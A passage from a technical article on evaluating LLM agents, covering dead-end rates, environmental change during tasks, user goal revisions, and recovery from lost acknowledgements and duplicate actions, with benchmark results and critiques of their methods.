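- without resets: p(1 + u + u² + … + uᵏ⁻¹), which approaches p/(p + d)

If the environment is reset between attempts, any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually complete the task, but without resets, dead ends limit its chance of success. For example, an agent might succeed on each attempt with probability p = 0.6, reach a dead end with probability d = 0.2, and fail but be able to try again with probability u = 0.2. Without resets, its chance of success is 72% after two attempts and can never exceed 75%.

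The assumption that second attempts are as good as first ones favours A. A half-finished task may be harder than a fresh one because the agent has to work out what it has already done, or easier if most of the work is complete.

The usual statistics for repeated attempts, pass^k and pass@k, are the same for agents A and B. Yao and colleagues, who proposed pass^k, estimate it from n runs with c successes as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Both agents succeed in 60 of 100 runs, so each has a pass^2 of about 36% and a pass@2 of about 84%. What the failed runs left behind doesn't affect either statistic, because the formulas count only successes.

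Relying on a high pass@k means assuming that each attempt starts from an intact state, as mentioned in the first section, and that somebody can pick out the successful attempt and discard the rest. The second assumption is reasonable for a program that writes code, where automatic tests can reject a bad version before anyone uses it, and for an agent that works in a disposable copy of a project, but not for an agent that sends payments. Yao and colleagues left out a method in which the agent reflects on a failure and tries again, because a customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer.

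In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) criticize resets more broadly. Most tests start each task fresh, whereas a long-running assistant carries old permissions, stored passwords and half-completed purchases into the next one. In the 435 works they surveyed, they found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such information than on how they correct it or recover from errors in it. They propose a test protocol that scores state changes and recovery as well as answers, though so far only as a pilot.

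### When every mistake ends the run

A benchmark's rules can also make a harmless mistake final. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) studies this in a small artificial workflow of eight operations, some of which must come before others. For each operation, the agent must also choose the right option from a list of two, four or eight, and the right option depends on the current value of a counter. Each completed operation changes a counter. The first invalid choice ends the run.

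Most of the 393,216 main runs used simple programs with deliberate weaknesses, to check whether the test detects those weaknesses. One result is that the length of the longest chain of dependent operations doesn't determine how hard a workflow is. For example, eight operations whose longest chain is two can form four independent pairs, or two layers in which all four operations of the first layer must come before any of the second. A program that tries a random order succeeds with probability 1/16 for the pairs and 1/70 for the layers.

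For programs with limited memory, keeping track of the world state mattered much more than this chain. A program that could remember only two counters always succeeded when the environment repeated all current values after each step. Without these reminders, it completed about 1.2% of workflows with eight counters, even though the full history was enough to calculate every value.

Anand and colleagues then let the programs retry. An invalid choice now left the state unchanged and counted against an allowance of errors. A program that guessed, but never repeated an option it had already tried, completed 6.5% of workflows with eight errors allowed and all of them with 56. The second result is guaranteed, because each workflow has eight operations with at most seven wrong options each, which limits the program to 56 errors. The program needed about 28 calls on average, compared with eight for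 a program that made no mistakes.

The workflow had not become easier. The original rule had made every wrong guess a dead end, much like a wrong submission in AgentBench.

A small trial shows how strongly this rule affects a score. GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 workflows, although 88 of its 96 actions (92%) were correct. If each action succeeds independently at that rate, the chance of eight correct actions in a row is about 50%, which matches the result. If the rules allowed one error per run, the same accuracy would give about 83%. This calculation is rough, and Anand and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from 16 runs of one model. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, completed none of 256 workflows, so its results don't show which features made the task harder.

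### How to compute a dead-end rate

To separate agents like A and B, a benchmark could report a dead-end rate alongside the success rate. For tasks that are solvable at the start, this is

dead-end rate = (runs that end in a state with P\*(s) = 0) / (all runs)

P\*(s) is the highest probability of success that any policy can achieve from state s. A has a dead-end rate of 0%, and B has a dead-end rate of 40%.

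If the transition rules are known, a program can compute the dead-end rate after the runs are over by searching for a plan from each failed run's saved final state to the goal. If the search finds a plan, the run was only unfinished. If it examines every reachable state without finding one, the run ended in a dead end. If it runs out of time, the run remains unclassified. For example, if 40 of 100 runs fail and the search classifies 22 as unfinished and 12 as dead ends, 6 remain unclassified and the dead-end rate is between 12% and 18%.

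The same method can find the action that caused the dead end. If nobody else acts on the environment, every state after a dead end is also a dead end, because the agent could have escaped the earlier state by passing through any later state that had a way out. The program can therefore use binary search, checking the state in the middle of the run and then repeating the process on the half in which the dead end began. A run of 500 steps needs about nine checks.

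Goldminer would be a good place to start checking whether a plan still exists after an agent fails. Its rules are complete, and breadth-first search solved all 20 tasks. Across all 13 domains, the search took six seconds on average. Proving that no plan exists can take longer than finding one, but it is probably feasible in tasks this small. The check could show whether GPT-4o destroyed the gold or just ran out of steps.

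The retail half of τ-bench is also suitable. Its tools are Python functions that always have the same effect in the same state, and an order's status determines which of them still work. A program could go through the recorded runs order by order, as in Yusuf Rossi's case, without calling a language model again. In the airline half, some tools don't enforce the policy, so an agent could escape certain dead ends by breaking the rules. The search there should use only the actions that the policy permits.

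AppWorld is too large to search exhaustively, but each task comes with a program that solves it from the starting state. Running that program from the state a failed agent left behind would partially test whether the task was still solvable. A pass would show that it was, but a failure would be inconclusive because another sequence of actions might have worked.

Nobody has a complete list of preconditions and effects for Jericho's games or for real computers, so an evaluator can't identify dead ends by searching it. The evaluator can instead save the state after a failure and let strong agents continue from copies of it. One success proves that the state wasn't a dead end, but repeated failure is weaker evidence that it was. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to about 14%, and a better agent might succeed more often. Anand and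 colleagues' random program, for example, failed in all 256 attempts at the two-layer workflow, although its exact chance of success was 1 in 70 per attempt. The probability of 256 failures in a row was about 2.5%.

Even a correct dead-end rate can mislead readers who don't know how many of the tasks contain dead ends. ALFWorld has no unwinnable states, so every agent would get a rate of zero there, including one that would destroy an object it needed in another environment. A benchmark should therefore also report how many of its tasks have a reachable dead end and how often an agent that acts at random ends up in one.

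## What happens when the world changes without the agent?

An evaluator who searches for a plan from a failed run's final state assumes that only the agent changes anything, which is rarely true outside a test. Colleagues edit shared files, other customers buy seats, servers fail, and users change their minds mid-task. Such changes can make a goal unreachable even when the agent has made no mistake, or make a goal that looked unreachable possible again.

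### Adding outside change to the task

Zhu, Zheng and Jin (2025), in *FD-Bench*, extend the formal task with a set of rules for how the environment changes by itself. Each step then has two parts:

sₜ₊₁ = T₂(T₁(sₜ, dₜ), aₜ)

T₁ applies the outside change dₜ to the current state sₜ, and T₂ applies the agent's action aₜ to the result. T₂ is the ordinary transition function, like the one in the file-move table. The agent chooses its action after observing sₜ, but the action runs in the changed state T₁(sₜ, dₜ), which the agent hasn't seen.

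Even the careful agent, which always checks for the copy before it deletes the source, can lose the file this way. Suppose it lists the files on the new server and sees the copy, so the world is in S1. A colleague who needs disk space then removes the copy, which returns the world to S0. The agent's next call deletes the source, which is now the only version left. A command that checks for the copy and deletes the source in one indivisible step would prevent this, but the agent has no such tool.

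Outside changes also weaken two earlier conclusions. Reading cannot create a dead end by itself, but it takes time, and a flight may sell out while the agent reads. Reversible actions are also no longer always safe. An agent that books the wrong flight can fully undo the booking if cancellation is free, but someone may have taken the last seat on the right flight in the meantime.

The formula leaves the goal fixed. Representing a user who revises the request also requires a goal Gₜ that can change from step to step. The table shows how each source of change can affect an agent.

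| Source of change | An observation becomes outdated | A dead end appears | A blocked path reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | An egg hatches in ScienceWorld after the agent has noted where it is | The recycle bin empties with the only copy in it | Night ends in Minecraft and travel is safer again |
| Chance | Fire spreads into a corridor that was clear | Fire blocks the only exit | A server comes back after an outage |
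| Other people | A colleague renames a file the agent has just listed | A customer buys the last seat | A customer cancels and frees a seat |
| The user | The user now wants a barbecue instead of an indoor dinner | The user changes the travel date after the agent has spent the budget on a non-refundable ticket | The user raises the budget |

An agent can plan around a schedule it knows by treating the time as part of the state. It needs probabilities to plan around chance events. Other people are harder to predict because they may react to what the agent does. The user may be unpredictable too, but the agent can usually ask the user directly.

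Changes outside the agent's control can reopen a path, which complicates the definition of a dead end. Suppose a flight is full, but at each step there is a 2% chance that a passenger cancels. An agent that keeps checking for 20 steps has a 33% chance of getting a seat (1 − 0.98²⁰). Under the definition by Kolobov and colleagues, the state is not a dead end if the transition probabilities include cancellations. A search that considers only the agent's own tools would wrongly classify the state as a dead end. Binary search for the fatal action also becomes unreliable, because a solvable state may follow an unsolvable one.

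### When is it worth checking first?

If the world can change at any moment, each check adds to the risk that the agent will lose its chance to act. Suppose one seat is left on a flight, and it has a 5% chance of selling at each step. An agent that books at once has a 20% chance of making an irreversible error, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, so it succeeds 80% of the time. If four checking steps remove the risk of error completely, the agent succeeds whenever the seat is still there, with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. If it needs five steps, the probability falls to 77.4%, and booking at once would have been better.

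In practice, early checks often remove more risk than later ones. The next table assumes that each check halves the remaining risk of error.

| Checking steps | Seat still available | Remaining risk of error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 10% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 2.5% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 1.3% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.6% | 76.9% |

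Here the agent should check once or twice and then book. A real agent would rarely know these probabilities, but it may know whether it is dealing with the last seat or a file that nobody else uses.

The calculation treats both kinds of failure as equally bad. But if someone else buys the seat, the user still has the money, whereas a wrong ticket may cost 200 euros. Many users would therefore accept the slightly lower success rate of five careful steps.

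The best order changes if the agent can cancel for free. It can book at once, check for four steps, and use a fifth step to cancel if the booking was wrong. In that case the right seat is still available with probability 77.4%, so the chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.774, or about 95.5%. Some airlines also let customers hold a seat for a while before paying, so an agent that holds the right seat can check without losing it to another buyer.

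### A clock that runs while the agent thinks

In the examples so far, time has passed in steps, but in real life it also passes while a model is reasoning. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, includes this effect in a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and twelve apps, such as email, calendar and shopping. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so a message can arrive before the agent has finished thinking about the last one. The harness adds any waiting notifications to the agent's context before the next model call.

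Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios, of which 800 are original tasks in five groups: Execution, Search, Ambiguity, Adaptability and Time. In one Adaptability task, the agent arranges to view a property with the user's friend Kaida and must update the calendar if she suggests another property or time. In one Time task, the agent asks colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The other 320 scenarios are modified versions of 160 of these tasks. Half of the modified scenarios add tool failures and irrelevant events, such as spam emails (Noise), and the other half replace apps with other agents (Agent2Agent).

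The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The labels after GPT-5 show how much reasoning the model did.

| Model | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Time | All seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
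| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 | 25.8 |

More reasoning helped GPT-5 everywhere in this table except on the Time tasks, where it made the model too slow. Froger and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 8.1% to 26.7%. Because the tasks and models stay the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the time a model spends generating text while its environment changes. It doesn't measure the full effect of outside changes, since messages and deadlines still arrive in instant mode.

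The scores for the other groups don't support a similar conclusion. Adaptability scores are lower than Execution scores, but the two groups use different tasks, and the Adaptability tasks have no version in which Kaida never replies. Noise combines outside events with tool failures, so its scores don't isolate the effect of outside events.

Gaia2's scoring can also make a harmless mistake impossible to recover from. It compares the agent's changes with a reference set and requires the same number of changes. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) found in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that this penalises agents that correct a mistake and reach the right final state.

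Late or missing events probably don't explain the failures. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a rerun of 25 Time and 25 Adaptability scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5, on both Gaia2's own software and a separate implementation. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time. Results differed between the two systems about as often as they did between repeated runs on the same system.

Newer scores are scarce. A June 2026 copy of Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still lists GPT-5 (high) first with 42.1%, and its latest entry dates from September 2025. Caciolai and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they counted a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so their scores can't be compared with those in the table. In their tests, Adaptability was still harder than Execution and Search. They left out the Time tasks and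 chose four groups they considered furthest from solved. This suggests that agents had improved a lot on Time by mid-2026, though they give no Time scores to confirm it.

Agents that delegate work may notice changes especially late. In many systems, a main agent assigns subtasks to sub-agents and revises its plan only when one of them finishes. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a sub-agent is to finish in time. If it works for H steps and its instructions become outdated at a random point, it has a δ/H chance of finishing within δ steps of the change. If it works for 40 steps and the change needs a response within 10, the chance is 25%.

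One proposed system lets a sub-agent pause at any point and ask for new instructions. This raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative across three benchmarks. One benchmark was a subset of Gaia2, but the others covered research and software engineering, so the average doesn't show how much the method helps when the environment changes.

### When the user also acts

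In the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), both the agent and the user can change the world. GPT-4.1 plays the user, a customer whose phone has a fault, such as mobile data that doesn't work. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or restart the phone. The customer has 30 tools and the agent has 13. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, the customer has no tools and can only talk.

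GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks as the agent, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks. These results are from 2025, and GPT-5.5 has since set a new record on the telecom tasks.

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the customer, Barres and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent had all the tools and a written summary of the problem. Success was 18 percentage points lower in the normal version than in this one for GPT-4.1, and 25 points lower for o4-mini. The gap measures the added difficulty of working through another person, including getting information from them. It is weak evidence about how agents handle unexpected change, because the customer mostly does what the agent asks. Only the agent or the customer acts in each turn, so the phone never changes while the agent is thinking.

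The simulated customers also made mistakes. Human reviewers found errors that made the task impossible in 13 of 100 airline conversations, 6 of 50 retail conversations and 3 of 50 telecom conversations. These errors include contradicting the customer's goal and moving the world into an irreversible state. The agent is not at fault for these failures, so a dead-end rate for τ²-bench should exclude these runs or count them separately.

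### Escaping a spreading fire

FD-Bench comes closer to isolating outside change. Its agent has to escape a room, represented as a grid with walls, moving obstacles and fire. In one example, the shortest route would take 8 moves if the fire stayed still, but the fire spreads by one cell every two rounds, so the shortest safe route takes 10.

Zhu and colleagues generated 500 such scenarios and tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, with and without the changes. They kept only maps that were solvable in both conditions, so the fire never made a scenario unsolvable from the start. GPT-4's success rate fell from 74.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4o mini's from 80.8% to 12.0%. The other six models solved almost nothing even when the fire stood still, so their results show little about the effect of change.

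The choice of maps makes the drop larger than it would be for fires in random places. Zhu and colleagues kept only maps where the shortest route had a different length in the two conditions. If the fire makes the shortest route longer, it has blocked every route of the original length. A model that finds the shortest route but ignores the fire would fail on every such map.

Separate tests of each skill suggest that ignoring the fire was only part of the problem. GPT-4 scored 90 out of 100 at recognising which moving elements mattered, but worked out the rule for how the fire spread in only 21.0% of cases. Even when given the correct rule and forecast, it planned a successful route in only 13.4% of cases, so combining a forecast with a plan was evidently hard in itself. Because the model had to write out the whole route in advance, the test measures prediction and planning but not how well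 an agent reacts when it sees the fire move.

### Changes before the agent starts

An agent can also go wrong because of something that happened before its first step. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 47 tasks in seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading app. A random seed determines what the applications contain at the start and when tools fail.

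In the most common serious error, which Li and colleagues call "clean-slate" bias, the agent assumes that the environment starts out empty. In their example, the shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the items the user wants and checks out without looking in the cart, so it also buys the banana. It could have prevented this by reading the cart once and removing the banana before checkout. Afterwards, it needs a refund to undo the purchase.

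Gemini 3 Flash had the best success rate, 55.3%, while three human volunteers using the same tools averaged 93.6%. The gap can't be attributed to leftover items alone, because agents also had to choose among more than 300 tools, follow hidden dependencies between them and deal with random failures. To isolate the effect of leftover items, Li and colleagues would have to run the same tasks with an empty cart and compare the results.

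### Several kinds of change at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several kinds of change in one grid puzzle. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, usually within 200 steps, but sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Hazards can spread at every step. Every 25 steps the "weather" changes how reliable actions are, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent to a fixed tile. The agent's abilities can also get worse, for example when its moves start to fail more often.

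The table gives the percentage of games each model won, with 50 games for each grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These games also have false observations, hidden rules and moves that fail by chance, so the scores don't isolate the effect of outside change. Some losses may also be unavoidable. The standard map contains only two keys, and the agent has to get the third from special tiles or hidden cells. A special tile gives a key half the time if the agent has enough energy. If a map has two such tiles, each works only once, and no hidden cell contains a key, even a perfect player loses a quarter of the games.

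Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time with the rest switched off, which is the right way to isolate a cause. More hazard spread generally lowered success. Sudden relocation sometimes helped, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps, perhaps because this let it see more of the map without having to travel. But each data point comes from only five games. Even winning all five is compatible with a true success rate of about 55% at the usual 95% level, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

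### When the user changes the goal

A user's revision can turn a correct action into a mistake after the fact. Zhai and colleagues study this case in *Revisable by Design*, where the user can send new instructions while the agent is working. For each of their four classes of action, they derive what a revision costs if it conflicts with an action the agent has already taken:

| Class | Example | Cost of a conflicting revision |
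|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (used here for read-only actions) | Searching for venues | None |
| Reversible | Drafting a guest list | The cost of the inverse action |
| Compensable | Sending a proposal by email | An unavoidable cost, such as sending a correction |
| Irreversible | Making a final payment | The agent can't fully satisfy the new request |

These consequences follow from the definitions, and a better model can't avoid them once it has acted. The table assumes that an available inverse still works, but as an earlier section showed, it may not if somebody has since edited the same file.

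To handle a revision, their agent looks through its record for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it where possible, then removes the later part of its context and makes a new plan.

Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, but the proof covers only methods that discard everything after a single point. Suppose an agent books a venue and then a photographer, and the user changes only the venue. The method cancels both bookings, even if the photographer still suits the new plan and cancelling only the venue would avoid the photographer's cancellation fee.

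### What StreamBench measures

To test the method, Zhai and colleagues built StreamBench, which has three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven methods. A second instance of the model rated each result from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the methods.

| Response to the revision | Quality | Wasted steps | Actions undone or compensated | Total steps | Tokens, thousands |
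|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the revision from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 | 77.1 |
| Undoes everything and restarts | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 | 116.6 |
| Returns to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136.8 |
| Continues with the new request | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 137.0 |
| Ignores the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 22.9 | 110.0 |

When the agent returned to the earliest conflict instead of restarting fully, it discarded 14.6 times fewer of the steps it had taken before the revision, at about the same quality. The total number of steps fell by only about 9%, and the agent used 17% more tokens. The clearer benefit is that it had fewer actions to undo or compensate for, each of which can mean another cancellation or confusing email.

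The ratio depends on when the revision arrives. In StreamBench, it comes immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and is designed to contradict that action. The method therefore discards about one step, while a restart also discards all the preparation. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in further runs with a scripted substitute for the model. When the revision came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, their method wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, a ratio of only 3.7.

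The quality result also depends on the model. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5, with 60 runs per method, returning to the earliest conflict scored 2.07, a full restart scored 2.48, and ignoring the revision scored 2.08. Returning to the earliest conflict still wasted far fewer steps than a restart, but the final result was no better than ignoring the revision. Zhai and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble making a coherent new plan after going back.

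StreamBench isolates the effect of a revision fairly well, because one of its baselines receives the revised request at the start. With DeepSeek-V3, learning about the revision late lowered quality from 3.79 to 3.17, even with a full restart. However, the tools are simulated, and only the agent and the user change anything.

### Two problems with the theory

Zhai and colleagues define idempotent actions as those that don't modify the world. Their formula, however, expresses only the usual meaning, also used in the Model Context Protocol's hints, that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many harmful actions satisfy it. In the file move, calling "delete source" in S0 destroys the only copy, and calling it again changes nothing, so the formula would put this deletion in the class whose conflicts do no harm. The experiments avoid the problem because every action in that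 class is a search or another read. For real tools, it would be better to call the class "read-only" and ignore the formula.

The other, more serious problem concerns a task's reversibility ratio ρ, which Zhai and colleagues define as the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. They claim that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost. This would follow if agents called all tools equally often, but they don't. An agent with one tool for reading and one for paying has a ratio of 0.5. If it reads nine times and pays once, it has taken one such action, whereas the claimed average is at least five.

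StreamBench itself contains a counterexample. In the event-planning task with a ratio of 0.25, the agent takes eight read-only or reversible steps before its first compensable action, at step 9. The claimed minimum for nine steps is 6.75 actions that are neither read-only nor reversible, but the agent takes only one. The share of tools can also underestimate the number of such actions, since an agent with nine reading tools and one payment tool could make half its calls to the payment tool. Using the share of calls instead would fix the count. Even then, an action is a problem only if the revision conflicts with it, so a booking that still suits the user does not need to be undone.

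Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps, which makes sense if the user is the only source of change. When other customers are booking too, the agent may lose the seat while it waits. Suppose planning the rest of a trip takes ten more steps, and at each step there is a 3% chance that the user changes the date and a 5% chance that the last seat sells. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket now, there is a 26% chance that the user will no longer want it by the end of planning. If the agent waits until then to buy, there is a 40% chance that the seat will be gone. A ticket with free cancellation would let the agent book now and cancel if the user changes the date.

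## Can agents recover from a failed step, and do they notice when they cannot?

An agent sometimes can't tell whether an action succeeded. For example, if the connection drops after it sends a payment for a ticket, the tool returns a timeout instead of a receipt, and the agent doesn't know whether it has the ticket.

### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an agent is renewing a customer's subscription. It submits the charge and the payment service takes the money, but the confirmation gets lost on the network. The agent sees only an error, so it submits the charge again and the customer pays twice.

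In a lost acknowledgement, a service makes a change but the confirmation never reaches the agent, so the agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if its request had been lost on the way to the service. If that lost request was a charge, nobody has paid and the agent should send it again. But the agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the request or the confirmation was lost.

Some actions, such as "delete source" in the file move, are safe to repeat. Payments, emails and support tickets are riskier to repeat because every call that gets through adds another one.

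A common remedy is for the agent to look up the customer's recent charges before it tries again. Another is to send every copy of the request with the same label, called an idempotency key. A server that supports these keys carries out the first copy and answers any later ones with the original result.

### The same run with and without a fault

An agent that fails after a timeout may have been unable to do the task anyway. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs tasks in pairs, with the same workflow, model, harness and random seed for both runs. The first run is normal, and in the second, the test software lets one change go through but withholds the confirmation.

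Let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run of pair i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. With N pairs, of which D have a successful normal run, the three success rates are

- without faults: D / N
- with a fault, over all pairs: (1/N) Σ Fᵢ
- conditional recovery: (1/D) Σ CᵢFᵢ

Conditional recovery leaves out the pairs in which the agent failed even without a fault.

The main study used 12 workflows from areas such as payments, databases and messaging, with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. It had 2,880 pairs. The normal run succeeded in 2,406 of them (83.54%), and the agent also succeeded despite the fault in 1,124 of those (46.72%). Over all pairs, that is a success rate of 39.03% with a fault, which is the product of the other two rates:

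0.8354 × 0.4672 = 0.3903

The product is exact because no agent succeeded with the fault after failing without it. Any such successes would have counted toward the overall rate but not the product.

Checking only the final state would miss some of the damage. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the final balance is correct, but the customer was overcharged until the refund. UndoBench therefore logs every call, including its target, whether the change took effect, and whether the confirmation arrived. If a target should change once but changes n times, n − 1 of those changes are duplicates. An agent has recovered only if the final state is correct and the log has no duplicate or missing effects.

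The study compared three ways of responding to an error:

| Response | Conditional recovery | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry: send the call again, up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Send an idempotency key with each call | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal was a restricted version of EvoUndo, the undo system by the same four researchers. It couldn't query the server to find out what had happened, so it usually retried.

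The advantage of idempotency keys over naive retry was not statistically clear. Only three of the 12 workflows had a server that checked the keys. Three more were safe from duplicates for other reasons; Git, for instance, does not allow the same tag to be created twice. The other six had no protection, and in five of them every run produced a duplicate, whether the retry was naive or used a key.

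One of the 12 workflows failed even without faults. With naive retry, eight of the other 11 recovered either 0% or 100% of the time, so the average recovery rate of 46.72% depends heavily on which tools were in the test. Whether an action could be undone mattered less. Both messaging workflows were irreversible, but with naive retry one always recovered and the other never did.

### Before, during and after the change

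Sah and colleagues then moved the fault to different points, using the larger models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The table gives conditional recovery for the four workflows that have intermediate steps where a change can stop halfway. It also includes a method that checks the server before retrying.

| Response | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
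| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Check first, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If the fault comes before the change, there is nothing to duplicate, and all the methods do about equally well. If the fault comes after the change, checking helps a lot because the agent can find out that its call went through.

Faults during the change were the hardest to handle. In one workflow, the agent deploys a new version of a service and then redirects traffic to it. The check showed that the new version was already running, so the agent redirected traffic without deploying again and succeeded every time. The check never led to recovery in the other three workflows. In one, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked the next command. In another, the check didn't detect a half-finished upload. In the third, a partly created database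 table didn't match the database's catalogue.

If none of the agent's tools can remove the lock file, the interrupted call has created a dead end.

In a final experiment, every server in all 12 workflows removed duplicates. Conditional recovery for the two larger models rose from 33.20% with ordinary key support to 97.24% (741 of 762 runs), and there were no duplicates. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model's first response was invalid or empty and it never called a tool. In the other four, the server suppressed the duplicate, but the model then failed to continue properly.

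### What do these figures say about the agents?

These recovery rates are weaker evidence about the models than the headline result suggests, because the software around the model sets the retry rule. Under naive retry, that software resends a failed call even if a careful model would have checked first. Larger models did not recover more often under this rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in 21.08% of runs and GLM-5.2 in 21.89%, about half the rate of the two small Llama models. The test also covered only 12 workflows, and repeating them with 20 seeds does not widen the range of tools tested.

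Another limitation of the main study is that the change had always gone through, so an agent could avoid every duplicate by never retrying. In an additional test in which the agent checked before retrying, it recovered in every run of the 11 workflows it could do. In seven of them, though, the check didn't reveal the result, and the agent did not retry. If the payment had failed, this would have left the customer without a subscription.

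Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, closes this gap by including pairs of timeouts that look identical to the agent. In one the change has happened and in the other it hasn't, so neither always retrying nor never retrying works for both. The basic setup also lets the model decide whether to retry. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. The table shows how often the agent duplicated an action.

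| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, although the change went through | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error, although the change went through | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, and the request takes effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the weaker ones are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. After an ordinary lost acknowledgement, the frontier models almost always checked before acting, which is far from UndoBench's 53.33%. An experiment by Li suggests why the results differ. When Li added automatic retries beneath four of the models, the share of faulted runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries happened before the model could see that anything had gone wrong.

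Each task ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Removing it raised the rate of duplicates after faults that a check could resolve from 29% to 51% for the weaker models, but only from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. Agents were no more careful with irreversible actions. When it was unclear whether an action had gone through, they repeated it without checking in 9.6% of cases for emails and comments and 6.3% for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance.

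Another small study, with two tasks and 300 runs, supports checking first. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a checking step around the tools of one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, against an agent told to retry without checking. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in one task and from 76% to 20% in the other.

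A separate comparison in the same paper tested whether the benefit came from the check or the retry. Success was about 58% for an agent that only retried, 80% for one that checked and never retried, and 72% for one that checked and then retried if necessary. The gap between the last two is small, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from the check.

### A duplicate is not always a dead end

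A second charge is usually compensable because the agent or the shop can refund it. Nobody can recall a second email, but the recipient has the information, so the original task may well be complete. Li scores task completion and duplication separately. In his main comparison of recovery methods, GPT-6 Sol reached the required result in nearly all runs with a fault but duplicated something in 20% of them.

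UndoBench counts all such runs as failures. It treats a duplicate as final because the log keeps the second charge even after a refund. This is reasonable for a test of safe execution, but it means the 53.33% doesn't measure how often agents reach dead ends. A second charge that empties a customer's account may create a real dead end, but sending a newsletter twice doesn't.

### Why checking is sometimes not enough

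The third fault in Li's table causes a duplicate action even when the agent checks before retrying. The first request is still in transit when the agent checks, so the agent finds nothing and sends a new request. Both requests then take effect.

Li proves that, in general, no amount of checking can tell an agent whether an action that timed out will still take effect. If an agent sends a payment and gets a timeout, the payment may never happen or may happen after a delay, and until it happens the two cases look the same to the agent.

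1. To complete the task in the first world, the agent must eventually send the payment again.
2. Until the delayed payment appears, every check gives the same result in both worlds.
3. If the delay is long enough, the agent therefore sends the payment again in the second world as well.
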